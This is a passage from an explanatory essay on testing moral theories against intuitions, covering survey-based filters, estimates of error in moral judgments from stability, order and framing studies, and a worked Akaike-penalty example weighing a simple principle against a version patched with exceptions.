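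The article concludes that a moral theory should fit an intuition if everyone who understands the issue shares it, or if a large majority of them do and there is good reason to think the rest are mistaken. The following results come from applying this test to judgments that ethicists use.

| Judgment | What surveys found | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| It is sometimes wrong to kill others | 99% of 196 people agreed | Yes |
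| We should sometimes keep our agreements | 99% of 196 agreed | Yes |
| It is better not to spend your life in a machine that supplies pleasant experiences | Over 90% agreed | Probably |
| You should keep a promise even if breaking it would do slightly more good | 23% of 77 did not share this view | Probably not |
| You may not push the man off the footbridge | About 40% of 467 and of 114 said you may | No |
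| A world where the virtuous are happy and the vicious unhappy is better than the reverse | 46% of 196 did not share this view | No |
| A judge should punish a reformed murderer even if it does no good | 61% of 196 did not share this view | No |

The verdict on the transplant case may also pass the filter, unless utilitarians can explain convincingly why almost everyone gets it wrong. But the filter removes most other disputed cases, and we need disputed cases to distinguish between the theories. Act utilitarians, Kantians and followers of Ross all accept that we should sometimes keep our agreements, so that judgment doesn't favor any of their theories over the others.

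Shared judgments can still support further conclusions when combined. Nearly everyone thinks you must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins your clothes. Peter Singer argues that you must also give up a large part of your income to save children far away, because distance makes no moral difference. But for the argument to rely only on shared judgments, almost everyone would have to accept the claim about distance too.

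For most purposes, it is better to keep disputed cases and record how many people gave each verdict. The size of the minority then helps testers estimate how likely the majority verdict is to be wrong.

### Which conditions make a judgment considered

The usual conditions for a considered judgment, such as calm, adequate information and no personal stake, seem neutral because they also apply outside ethics. Frightened people make more mistakes in arithmetic, and, as Huemer observes, courts keep a defendant's friends and enemies off the jury.

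Even these conditions can favour a theory, though, if a tester applies them strictly. Parents have a stake in questions about what parents owe their children. If a tester excludes them for that reason, the data will lack the judgments of the people who know most about the subject, and may come to favour act utilitarianism, which gives your own child's good no extra weight. Requiring people to be calm excludes indignation, which might be how some people notice an injustice.

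Huemer goes further. He looks for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and distrusts those that are peculiar to one culture or that favour the person who has them. He also distrusts intuitions that favour behaviour that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. This last rule counts against the belief that we owe much more to our own children than to strangers, and so removes a standard objection to act utilitarianism. Huemer says that his approach probably offers the best hope for revisionary theories such as utilitarianism. The rule is therefore not neutral between the theories, though it may still be right, since evolution may well have biased us here.

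A tester can reduce this problem by writing filters that mention only the person and the circumstances, never the verdict. Such a filter might exclude people who stand to gain from their answer or who misread the case. The tester should set these rules before seeing any answers. The tester can apply rules about content, like Huemer's rule about reproduction, in a second analysis to see whether they change the ranking of the theories.

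Checks on understanding matter more than one might expect. In the survey about the experience machine, all but one of the people who gave the minority answer said they had misunderstood the question or ticked the wrong box. Excluding the mistaken answers raised agreement to 99%. A tester should check everybody's answers this way, because checking only the minority can raise agreement but not lower it.

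If a judgment fails a filter, the tester should discard it, but should not adopt the opposite judgment in its place. Huemer points out that if you learn that your intuition that incest is wrong comes from cultural or biological programming, this gives you a reason not to rely on the intuition, but no evidence that incest is permissible.

### Testing a theory by acting on it

So far the data have come from people who read or hear about a case. Held (1983) proposed in *The Validity of Moral Theories* that people test theories in real situations, by acting and then judging what they have done. Suppose a theory implies that you should keep a promise to a friend, but you break it to help someone else. If you judge afterwards that you did the right thing, that judgment counts against the theory.

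You can also test a theory by seeing whether you approve of what other people do. Someone who believes in retribution may expect to approve when a wrongdoer gets a deserved punishment, then watch it happen and find that they don't approve. Held thinks thought experiments can't replace such experiences, because they only test whether one part of a person's moral outlook fits another.

One objection is that the test is circular, because you need a moral theory to judge that you acted rightly. Held replied that scientific observations also depend partly on theory, and that a test requires only some independence from theory. People sometimes find that their response to an event conflicts with the theory they brought to it. She would discard a response that came from nausea, drink or popular opinion, and would not count a failure of will as a choice.

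She expected some disagreement but thought that critics exaggerate it by comparing easy observations with hard moral questions. People agree that litmus paper has turned blue and disagree about whether a particular woman should have an abortion. But they would also agree that it is better for someone to be out of severe pain, if nothing else is affected. The main theories again share this judgment, so it doesn't help a tester choose between them.

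Held's method has an advantage when a written case leaves out something important. In her example, someone who thinks helping people matters less than not harming them is then dismayed to see people starve because nobody would help. The dismay might correct a mistaken view, or it might be an overreaction, since the philosopher Peter Unger argues that we respond too strongly to conspicuous suffering. Experience alone can't show which explanation is right.

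Some cases also can't ethically be tested this way. A surgeon can't kill a patient to find out whether it was right. People who have already acted have a motive to approve of what they did, so they don't meet the condition that the judge should have no stake. Held's proposal works best for small matters, such as everyday promises, and for judgments about real events that the tester did not cause. A tester can collect both kinds of judgment and compare them with verdicts on matching imagined cases.

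### A sample record

According to Arridge, the data are propositions, such as that the surgeon may not operate, and we get them from intuitions. A useful record contains the proposition and enough about its source for others to decide how far to trust it. The record below is for a new survey on Ross's promise, using the version of the case from the 2023 article.

| What to write down | Entry |
|---|---|
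| The case, without moral terms except where they are part of the facts | Alice will die tomorrow. She has promised Becky to give $1,000 to Becky's favourite charity, which will accept no more than that. A second charity is equally good and effective but accepts no less than $1,001. Alice can't afford to give to both, and nobody will ever find out which she chose. |
| The question and possible answers | What should Alice do? She must keep the promise; she must give the $1,001; she may do either; don't know. |
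| Each theory's prediction | Act utilitarianism: she must give the $1,001. Ross: she must keep the promise. |
| Kind of judgment | Verdict on an imagined case |
| The judges | Number, country, method of recruitment, training in philosophy, and any theory they already favour |
| Conditions | Time taken, anything they stand to gain, and whether they knew the case before |
| Understanding | Everyone answers two questions: will anybody find out, and which gift is larger? |
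| Verdicts | The number who chose each answer, with their confidence, before and after hearing the main arguments |
| Reasons | Each person's explanation, which the tester asks for only after the first verdict |
| Exclusions | The number of answers removed under each rule, and what those answers were |
| Earlier results | 23% of 77 people did not share Ross's verdict |

Alice's death and the secrecy are meant to block the utilitarian reply that breaking a promise damages trust or weakens a useful habit. The tester should fill in the predictions before collecting any answers. Ross's prediction is clear for one extra dollar, but he gave no figure for how much extra good would justify breaking a promise. If the second charity's minimum were $5,000, someone would have to decide what his theory predicts.

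## Estimating how much error the data contain

Suppose 100 people answer the question about Alice's promise. Seventy say she must keep it, and 30 say she must give the $1,001. The two answers can't both be right, so if the question has a right answer, at least 30 people are mistaken. We can't tell from the count what kind of mistake they made, and each kind needs a different remedy.

Some people may have answered carelessly or found the choice close, and would answer differently next week. This random error goes in different directions for different people, so it tends to cancel out in a large sample. If each person has an independent 8% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict of eleven people will be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

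Some people may have a settled view that differs from the majority's. A tester who treats this disagreement as noise will discard the minority's view without reason to think it false.

The 70 may also be the ones who are wrong. If human minds overrate promises, perhaps because our ancestors depended on reliable partners, this bias pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. A larger survey will then only make the tester more confident in a false verdict, and may lead them to reject a true theory.

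Researchers have four main ways of looking for these errors.

| What the researchers do | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people the same question again | Random error and changes of mind | Mistakes that people repeat |
| Give random groups different orders or wordings | A bias that the difference triggers | Individual changes that cancel out, and biases that both versions trigger |
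| Give the same people both versions | How many people the difference affects | Biases that both versions trigger, and people who notice the similarity and stay consistent |
| Survey many people or countries | Disagreement, once repeated questions have shown how much of it is random | Mistakes that everyone shares |

None of these designs can reveal a mistake that everyone makes every time, whatever the wording.

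### Asking the same question again

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, most of them British, about six dilemmas in which an agent can cause one death to save five people. The participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then answered again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of the answers crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The figure was 10% for the footbridge dilemma, 8% for transplant and 20% for the least stable dilemma.

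These reversals set a lower limit on the error rate. When someone gives two incompatible verdicts on the same act, at least one is false. If 14% of the pairs contain a false verdict, at least 7% of all the verdicts are false. The true figure could be much higher, because people who repeat an answer may be wrong both times.

A tester has to add assumptions to turn this limit into an estimate. Suppose every verdict has the same chance *e* of being false, and a person's second verdict is independent of the first. A reversal happens when exactly one of the two is false, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this equal to 0.14 gives *e* = 0.076, or about 8%. But *e* = 0.924 also solves the equation, because people who are wrong 92% of the time would reverse their answers as often as people who are right 92% of the time. Repeated answers can't distinguish these two cases, so the tester has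 to assume that people are usually right.

Reversals would be less worrying if people had thought about the cases between sessions and found good reasons to change their minds, because the tester could then keep the later answers. To check this, the researchers questioned 241 of the same people a third time. A reasoned change should last, but people who had reversed a verdict once were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas after thinking about or discussing them, and these people made about 19% of the first round of reversals.

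Perhaps the survey failed to engage people, and their judgments would be steadier in real life. Even so, a tester's survey data would still contain the error. Judgments about trolley-style dilemmas are also not unusually unstable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's answers to two questionnaires about general moral statements were about as stable as their verdicts on dilemmas.

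Recent studies have used a more realistic choice, in which two patients need a kidney and only one is available. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that repeated the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger one, with 52 people, participants kept to their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, but only 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. They took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They were least consistent when their other choices suggested that they saw the two patients' claims as nearly equal.

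The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from error in the models, so these figures don't directly measure how often people disagree with themselves or with others. Even models fitted to a simulated judge who followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time.

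In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the case, and the figure was higher when several features favoured each patient. These departures are mistakes if the usual answer is right, and there are more mistakes if it is wrong, so 6% to 20% is a lower limit on the error rate and the tester shouldn't halve it.

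Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers concluded that choices alone can't show which, and that studies should also collect people's reasons.

All these limits assume that one answer is right and the other wrong. In the kidney studies, people had to choose a patient even if they thought the two had equal claims, and someone who thinks so can choose differently each time without making a mistake. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person with several moral priorities that can conflict. Forcing this person to choose can produce arbitrary answers that look like inconsistency. In the paper's simulations, letting people report indecision often reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. The survey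 about Alice's promise therefore lists "she may do either" and "don't know" among its answers.

### The order of the cases

The order in which people read two cases doesn't affect whether the acts in them are right, so if it changes people's verdicts, some of those verdicts are mistaken. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and that it also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

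In a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether expertise or careful thought would protect people from bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), everyone rated a version of the bystander case, called Switch, and one of two versions of footbridge. In Push, the agent pushes a hiker into the path of a runaway boxcar, and in Drop, the agent pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

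Switch's average rating rose from 3.2, on the good side of the midpoint, when it came first to 4.2, just on the bad side, when it came second. The averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations (*d* = 0.62), conventionally a moderate difference. Order had smaller effects on Drop (*d* = 0.31) and Push (*d* = 0.18). People who had just condemned pushing the hiker seem to have carried some of that disapproval over to throwing the switch.

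More people gave Switch and Push the same rating when Push came first (45%) than when Switch came first (24%). A tester who always presents the cases in one order will therefore get a misleading estimate of how many people see a moral difference between them, which matters when testing a principle that treats the two cases differently.

Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order effects were no smaller. Philosophers who specialised in ethics, knew the cases or reported a stable opinion showed order effects at least as large as other philosophers did, though some of these groups were small. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a later study of five biases. Some of them affected expert ethicists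 too, although the experts sometimes did slightly better than lay people.

The evidence that order changes people's principles is weaker. In the first experiment, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect differed by 16 percentage points depending on the order of the cases. In the second, 59% supported it when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second, a difference that could easily be chance.

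*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of these experiments, found that order mainly changes verdicts on borderline cases. It also found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones, but judged that a real effect probably remained. Testers can remove the net bias toward one sequence by randomizing the order of the cases, and can identify which verdicts change with order by comparing groups that saw different sequences.

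### The wording of the question

In the same experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman described a disaster, such as a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and a riskier one had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers, 32% of those who read about lives saved chose the risky programme, compared with 79% of those who read about deaths. So at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

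It's less clear that any of them made a moral mistake. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a theory that counts only expected lives permits either. Some people may also read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600". It would then make sense to prefer the certain programme in the first version and the risky one in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because the wording had less effect on people who had just read a similar case in the opposite wording.

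Thomas (2008) argues in *The Non-moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions* that wording often changes what people believe about the facts of a case, which changes their moral verdict. If so, a clearer description should remove much of the bias, and in some experiments fuller descriptions did make wording effects disappear. A tester can check whether wording has changed people's factual beliefs by asking what they expect each option to lead to.

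The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that wording changes moral intuitions so easily that nobody should trust one without independent confirmation. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) reexamined the experiments he cited and estimated that about 80% of the judgments would have been the same under either presentation. If the other 20% change, and each version is used equally often, at least 10% of the answers are false, because a judgment that changes must be false under at least one version.

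Sinnott-Armstrong and his co-authors think such estimates are too low. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019) criticises a similar claim by the philosopher Joshua May, and adds that even effects as small as May supposes would be a problem. One difficulty is that most experiments give each wording to a different group. Suppose 60 out of 100 people approve of an act under each wording. The results would be the same whether nobody was sensitive to the wording or 20 people would switch from approval to disapproval and another 20 would switch the other way.

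To avoid this problem, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (*Moral framing effects within subjects*) gave the same people both versions. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some judgments. But about 14% of verdicts on dilemmas reverse after a week even when the wording stays the same, so a study of this kind also needs a group that reads one version twice, and only reversals beyond that group's rate are due to the wording.

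A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, which gives a better estimate of the average effect. In one, McDonald (2021) found that whether outcomes were described positively or negatively had a moderate effect on moral judgments (*d* = 0.50), which fell to *d* = 0.22 after a correction for unpublished negative results.

People's answers can depend on the form of a question as well as its wording. In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that changing how they asked could reverse which of two acts people judged more moral. A tester should therefore ask some people to rate each act separately and others to compare the two directly.

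### The disgust experiments

Some claims about moral error come from experiments on disgust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies in which people judged others more harshly after sitting at a dirty table or drinking something bitter. In another study, experimenters hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often", then had them read about Dan, a student representative who "often picks" discussion topics that appeal to both students and professors. Some of them thought Dan was up to something.

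These results have not held up well. The hypnosis experiments had only 45 and 63 participants. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reports several failed attempts to repeat findings of this type, and a lopsided pattern of results that suggests researchers left many failures unpublished. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), a meta-analysis of 50 published and unpublished studies, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found a very small average effect (*d* = 0.11), which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias (*d* = −0.01).

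A tester can therefore leave passing disgust out of the estimate. But the disgust in these experiments came from something unrelated to the act, like a bad smell. Disgust at the act itself, such as many people feel about incest, could still distort their verdicts.

### Disagreement across countries

In *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed website visitors' answers to the bystander, loop and footbridge cases. On average across countries, 81% approved of sacrificing one person in the bystander case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. If each question has one right answer for everyone, at least 19% of the bystander answers, 28% of the loop answers and 49% of the footbridge answers were wrong.

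Random error can't account for most of the split over the footbridge case. If everybody held the same view and the answers divided almost equally by chance, about half the people would reverse their verdict when asked again. Only 10% did so in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. Their sample was different and much smaller, but 10% is so far below half that much of the split must be stable disagreement.

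Approval was highest for the bystander case and lowest for the footbridge case in every country. This could be because people everywhere perceive a real moral difference between the cases or because they share a bias, and a survey can't show which. Overall approval of the sacrifices varied a good deal between countries, and was lower where it is harder to leave old relationships and form new ones. The researchers suggested that rejecting a sacrifice may show others that you are a trustworthy partner. If so, some verdicts may depend partly on how people want to appear.

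### Mistakes that everyone repeats

Agreement is reassuring only if people would not all make the same mistake. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, argues that they sometimes do, because all humans rely on certain mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes fail. For example, people assume that a tiny change makes no difference to how a thing should be classified. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap. But if that is always true, you can remove every grain and still have a heap. Nearly everyone accepts the judgment at each step, and will accept it again if asked tomorrow, but at least one of these judgments must be false.

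Williamson compares this to an experiment with a hidden design flaw, which gives the same wrong result in every laboratory. Re-examining the case may not help if people use the same shortcut again. He also warns that philosophers often let a single counterexample refute a theory, so one shared mistake can permanently rule out a true theory. Even a low error rate makes such a mistake likely. If 50 verdicts each have an independent 5% chance of being false, there is a 92% chance that at least one is false.

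His examples come from outside ethics, but moral thinking may use shortcuts too. "Do no harm" is good advice in almost every situation people face, but it could mislead them in a rare emergency where harming one person prevents a much greater harm. It is hard to show that a particular verdict comes from a shortcut that has failed, since followers of Ross would say that the duty not to harm is a real duty, even in an emergency.

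Contradictions can expose some shared mistakes. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that a person's stable intuitions can contradict each other, and gives the problem of moral luck as an example. Suppose two people drive home equally drunk, and one kills a child who runs into the road. It seems that the driver who killed the child deserves more blame, that the drivers differ only in their luck, and that luck can't affect how much blame someone deserves. These three judgments can't all be true, so if everyone accepts them, at least a third of everyone's judgments here are false, even though a repeated survey would find no instability or disagreement.

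### Debunking arguments

Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene argue that some verdicts on cases come from a shared bias of this kind. Such arguments are called debunking arguments because they try to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. For most of our evolution, Singer says, people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting or pushing, so they developed a strong emotional reaction against doing that. They had no chance to develop one against throwing switches. Singer thinks this explains why people reject pushing the man off the footbridge but accept turning the trolley. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

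Greene's brain-imaging studies found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like footbridge than with cases like the bystander's. He compares moral emotions to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones. For unusual problems he recommends slower reasoning about consequences, which he thinks favours utilitarian answers.

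Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second experiment gives this argument some support. Participants gave Push an average rating of 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7. Push and Drop both use a person's body to stop the boxcar, but in Drop the agent only pulls a lever, so the difference between their ratings seems to come from the physical contact. That difference is half of the gap between Push and Switch. The doctrine of double effect could explain the other half, which separates Drop from Switch. Even if physical contact is morally irrelevant, people would still rate Push and Switch differently after its influence was removed.

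The brain scans also can't show that physical contact is morally irrelevant, because that is a moral judgment, and Singer and Greene rely on it seeming true. This reliance isn't a serious problem for their argument, since followers of Kant and Ross would mostly accept the judgment too.

A more damaging reply is that evolution may explain abstract intuitions too, including the intuitions that pain is bad and that other people's welfare matters. Act utilitarianism depends on both. Singer answers that evolution would have made us care about relatives and allies, so it can't explain why it seems reasonable to give a stranger's good equal weight. He thinks we recognise this by reasoning. But reasoning needs a starting point, and if that is an evolved concern for other people, extending that concern to strangers doesn't make it more reliable.

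In one experiment, the influences Singer and Greene distrust seem to have affected judgments about abstract principles too. Among participants who weren't philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Push, compared with 50% after reading Drop. Physical contact isn't part of the doctrine, so people seem to have used it to justify a reaction that had another cause. The difference among philosophers was smaller, 63% against 57%, and could be chance. No participants judged the utilitarian principle, which may be less vulnerable. But utilitarians who distrust verdicts on cases because of these influences can't simply assume that judgments about principles are free of them.

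As with Huemer's rule about reproduction, a tester can apply this argument in a second analysis that leaves out verdicts involving physical contact. If act utilitarianism does better only in that analysis, its success depends on the debunking argument.

### A range for the error rate

Most of the figures so far describe individual answers, but a tester usually compares theories with the majority verdict on each case. Random error largely cancels out in a majority verdict, while shared bias doesn't, so the error in these verdicts needs a separate estimate, which can only be rough.

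We can start from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second experiment. The average verdict on Switch was on the good side of the scale in one order and on the bad side in the other, so it was wrong in at least one of them. Push and Drop stayed on the bad side in both. Three cases in two orders give six verdicts, so at least one in six, or 17%, was wrong. These cases are unusually hard. If a third of the cases in a data set are like them, and the rest contain no detectable error, about 6% of the majority verdicts will be false.

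No experiment sets an upper limit on the error, because some biases may affect everyone under every wording. One option is to assume that undiscovered influences matter as much as the known ones. Demaree-Cotton's estimate suggests that known influences change about one judgment in five. If undiscovered ones make another fifth of the majority verdicts false, the total error rises to about 25%.

A defensible range for the error rate of majority verdicts is therefore about 5% to 25%. This range depends on the assumptions that each question has one right answer for everybody and that the majority is right more often than not. A relativist, who thinks the right answer can differ from person to person, would count only people's inconsistency with themselves as a sign of error, which gives a minimum error rate of about 7% for individual verdicts on dilemmas. If error theorists are right, the range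 doesn't apply.

The range is for the average error rate across a data set, but the tester should set the rate for each case separately. The verdict that the surgeon may not operate is stable and widely shared, so its rate should be near the bottom of the range unless there is a specific reason to suspect a bias. People are so evenly divided over the footbridge case that its rate should be close to 50%. A higher error rate gives more reason to prefer a simple theory that misses some verdicts, so the tester can repeat the comparison with lower and higher rates to see whether the same theory still does best.

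## Scoring fit against complexity

A theory that matches every verdict in a data set also reproduces any false ones. Philosophers usually count a perfect fit as a success, so a tester needs a score that also reflects how much detail the theory needed to achieve it.

### How a perfect fit goes wrong

Suppose one quantity, y, always equals another, x. You measure y when x is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and get it right every time except at x = 2, where you write down 3. The straight line that fits these five points best is y = x + 0.2. It misses the four correct points by 0.2 and the wrong one by 0.8, which suggests that the wrong one is worth measuring again.

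A more complicated curve, y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4, passes through all five points, so no measurement looks suspicious. But when x is 6, the line gives 6.2 and the curve gives 51.

The curve is a polynomial, which is a sum of powers of x, each multiplied by an adjustable number. As Williamson explains, a polynomial with as many adjustable numbers as there are data points can pass through every point, whether or not the measurements are accurate. New measurements will then almost certainly miss the curve. A modeller who insists on a perfect fit has to add more adjustable numbers, and the new curve may look quite different from the old one. More data needn't bring the curves closer to the truth. Scientists call this mistake overfitting, and the number of adjustable parts a model's degrees of freedom.

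A moral theory's adjustable parts are its exceptions and special clauses. A theory with one for every awkward case can fit any set of verdicts, so no verdict will stand out as a possible mistake.

Rejecting a theory at its first counterexample can let one false verdict rule out a true theory for good. Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg call such a method error-fragile. According to Williamson, scientists rarely give up a theory over one observation. They may treat the observation as an anomaly until someone explains it or a rival theory accounts for both it and the other data.

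Philosophers who reject a theory over one case often replace it with a patched version. They tried to define knowledge this way for decades. When a counterexample showed that a definition was too strict, they added an alternative condition, and when one showed that it was too loose, they added a requirement. Each repair led to new counterexamples. Williamson compares this to early astronomers adding another small circle to a planet's path whenever their model didn't match what they observed.

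Adding a part to a theory is sometimes worth the extra complexity. Around 1960 Saul Kripke added one parameter, for a "possible world", to logicians' models, and logicians could then handle a whole class of statements about what is possible or necessary. Someone testing a moral theory needs a way to tell an addition like Kripke's from an ad hoc fix.

### Akaike's penalty

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober proposed a way to score fit against complexity in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). Philosophers had traditionally thought that the data can't show how complicated a curve to fit. Forster and Sober described a 1973 result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that uses the data to estimate how accurately a curve will predict. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls this "quite a revelation" because philosophers had tended to think that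 judging simplicity takes deep insight, and Akaike's result offered something close to a mechanical rule.

The rule starts from a model's likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the model were true. The likelihood of a long list of data is tiny, so statisticians use its natural logarithm, written ln. For verdicts, this logarithm is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

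Once someone has adjusted a model to fit a set of data, it will usually fit those data better than it fits new data from the same source. Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, the difference averages about one point of log-likelihood for each adjustable parameter. Subtracting that amount gives a fairer estimate of how well the model will predict:

score = log-likelihood − number of adjustable parameters

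(Textbooks often multiply this by −2, so that lower scores are better.)

When data are few and noisy, a simple model can predict better than a complicated one even if the truth is complicated, because the simple model has fewer parts for the noise to distort. Penalizing complexity therefore doesn't require assuming that the truth is simple.

### A worked example with 20 verdicts

Suppose a tester has collected verdicts on 20 cases. Theory A is a simple principle, such as act utilitarianism, and it fails to predict four of the verdicts. Theory B is the same principle with four exceptions, each written to fix one of those failures, so it fits all 20 verdicts. One exception might be "but a surgeon may not kill a patient for his organs".

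Suppose each verdict is independently mistaken with probability *e*, the error rate. If a theory is true, it matches each verdict with probability 1 − *e*. A theory that misses *m* of the 20 verdicts therefore has a log-likelihood of *m* ln *e* + (20 − *m*) ln(1 − *e*).

At an error rate of 0.1, this gives A a log-likelihood of 4 ln 0.1 + 16 ln 0.9 = −10.90. B gets 20 ln 0.9 = −2.11, and a penalty of one point for each exception lowers this to −6.11, which is still higher than A's score. At an error rate of 0.3, A gets −10.52 and B gets −7.13, which the penalty lowers to −11.13, so A scores higher.

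| Error rate | A | B before the penalty | B after the penalty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −12.80 | −1.03 | −5.03 | B |
| 10% | −10.90 | −2.11 | −6.11 | B |
| 20% | −10.01 | −4.46 | −8.46 | B |
| 25% | −10.15 | −5.75 | −9.75 | B |
| 30% | −10.52 | −7.13 | −11.13 | A |
| 40% | −11.84 | −10.22 | −14.22 | A |

B fits the verdicts perfectly in every row, but its log-likelihood falls as the error rate rises. If 30% of verdicts are mistaken, even the true theory should miss about six of 20, and it would match all 20 less than once in a thousand tries.

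An exception improves a theory's score only if the gain in fit exceeds the one-point penalty for adding it. Repairing one case replaces ln *e* with ln(1 − *e*), a gain of ln((1 − *e*)/*e*). This exceeds one point only if (1 − *e*)/*e* is greater than about 2.718, so the error rate *e* must be below about 27%. An exception that repairs two cases improves the score at error rates up to about 38%, and one that repairs four does so up to about 44%. The doctrine of double effect, which forbids causing harm as a means, could repair the wrong predictions in both the footbridge and transplant cases with a single clause, so it would score better than a separate exception for each.

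The error rate has to come from independent evidence, such as asking people the same question twice, because anyone who adds enough exceptions to a theory can claim that the data contain no mistakes. If the rate were fitted separately to each theory, A's best rate would be 20%, which gives a score of −10.01. B's would be zero, which gives a perfect log-likelihood of 0, and B would win by six points after the penalty.

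It is also better to use a separate error rate for each verdict where possible. If the transplant verdict has a 5% chance of being false, a theory gains 2.94 points by adding an exception to match it. If the footbridge verdict is about as likely to be false as true, adding an exception to match it gains almost nothing. A tester should therefore accept the exception about surgeons and reject one about pushing people off bridges.

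### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that A's four misses all involve physical contact, and that a bias against contact has distorted either all four verdicts or none. At an error rate of 10%, the chance that all four verdicts are wrong is then one in ten instead of one in 10,000. Repairing the misses gains B only 2.2 points instead of 8.8. The penalty for four exceptions, at one point each, now exceeds that gain, but the penalty for a single exception covering all four cases would not.

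The penalty of one point is also an assumption. Akaike's result applies to numerical parameters fitted to plenty of data, and an exception to a moral principle is only loosely similar. A well-known alternative, the Bayesian information criterion, sets the penalty at half the logarithm of the number of data points, or about 1.5 points per exception here. With that penalty, an exception that repairs one case improves the score only if the error rate is below about 18%.

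Neither penalty accounts for the fact that B's author chose the exceptions after seeing the results. There are 4,845 ways to choose four cases out of 20, so a tester who penalized that choice would subtract ln 4,845, or about 8.5 points, from B's score. B would then win only if the error rate were below about 11%.

These differences matter because the error rate of majority verdicts could reasonably be anywhere from about 5% to 25%. B wins throughout that range under Akaike's penalty, but A wins in part of it under the stricter penalties. A tester should report the error rate at which the winner changes under each penalty, so that readers can judge whether the actual rate is higher or lower.

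Counting exceptions is not a fully objective way to measure a theory's complexity. Williamson points out that a sine wave has only three adjustable numbers, for its height, frequency and starting point, but can fit all sorts of data if its frequency is high enough. A cubic curve has four and is much less flexible. A moral theory with few exceptions can also be flexible. "Produce the most good unless that would wrong someone" contains one exception, but its supporters can decide case by case who has been wronged. A tester should count such a clause only after someone has said what it covers in nonmoral terms.

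Preferring A also means treating four verdicts as mistakes, and those mistakes need explaining. Writing about knowledge, Williamson says that anyone who blames a counterexample on a faulty mental shortcut should identify the shortcut, give independent evidence that people use it, and show that it leads to the verdict in question. Without a requirement like this, a theorist could dismiss any awkward case by saying that accommodating it would be overfitting.

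### Doubtful intuitions and simple principles

The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, treats ethics as curve-fitting, with intuitions about cases as the data and sets of principles as the curves. He concludes that the larger the errors you expect in your intuitions, the simpler your principles should be, because large errors create bumps in the data that are easy to mistake for real features. A's win at an error rate of 30% is an example of this.

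Hanson applied the idea to health care. Many people think it is wrong to deny medical care to the poor, and conclude that there is a special right to medical care. Hanson argues that our ancestors looked after sick allies partly to show loyalty, and that this left us with strong feelings about health care without recognising the purpose of those feelings. If so, we should set those feelings aside, find principles that fit our intuitions about other subjects, and apply them to health.

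This is like drawing a curve across a gap in the data, which works well if nothing unusual happens in the gap. But the dispute is about whether health is special. Someone who thinks it is, because people need health to pursue almost anything else, could say that Hanson has left out the only data that would show this. His argument therefore depends on his account of where intuitions about health came from, which would have to discredit them much more than other intuitions.

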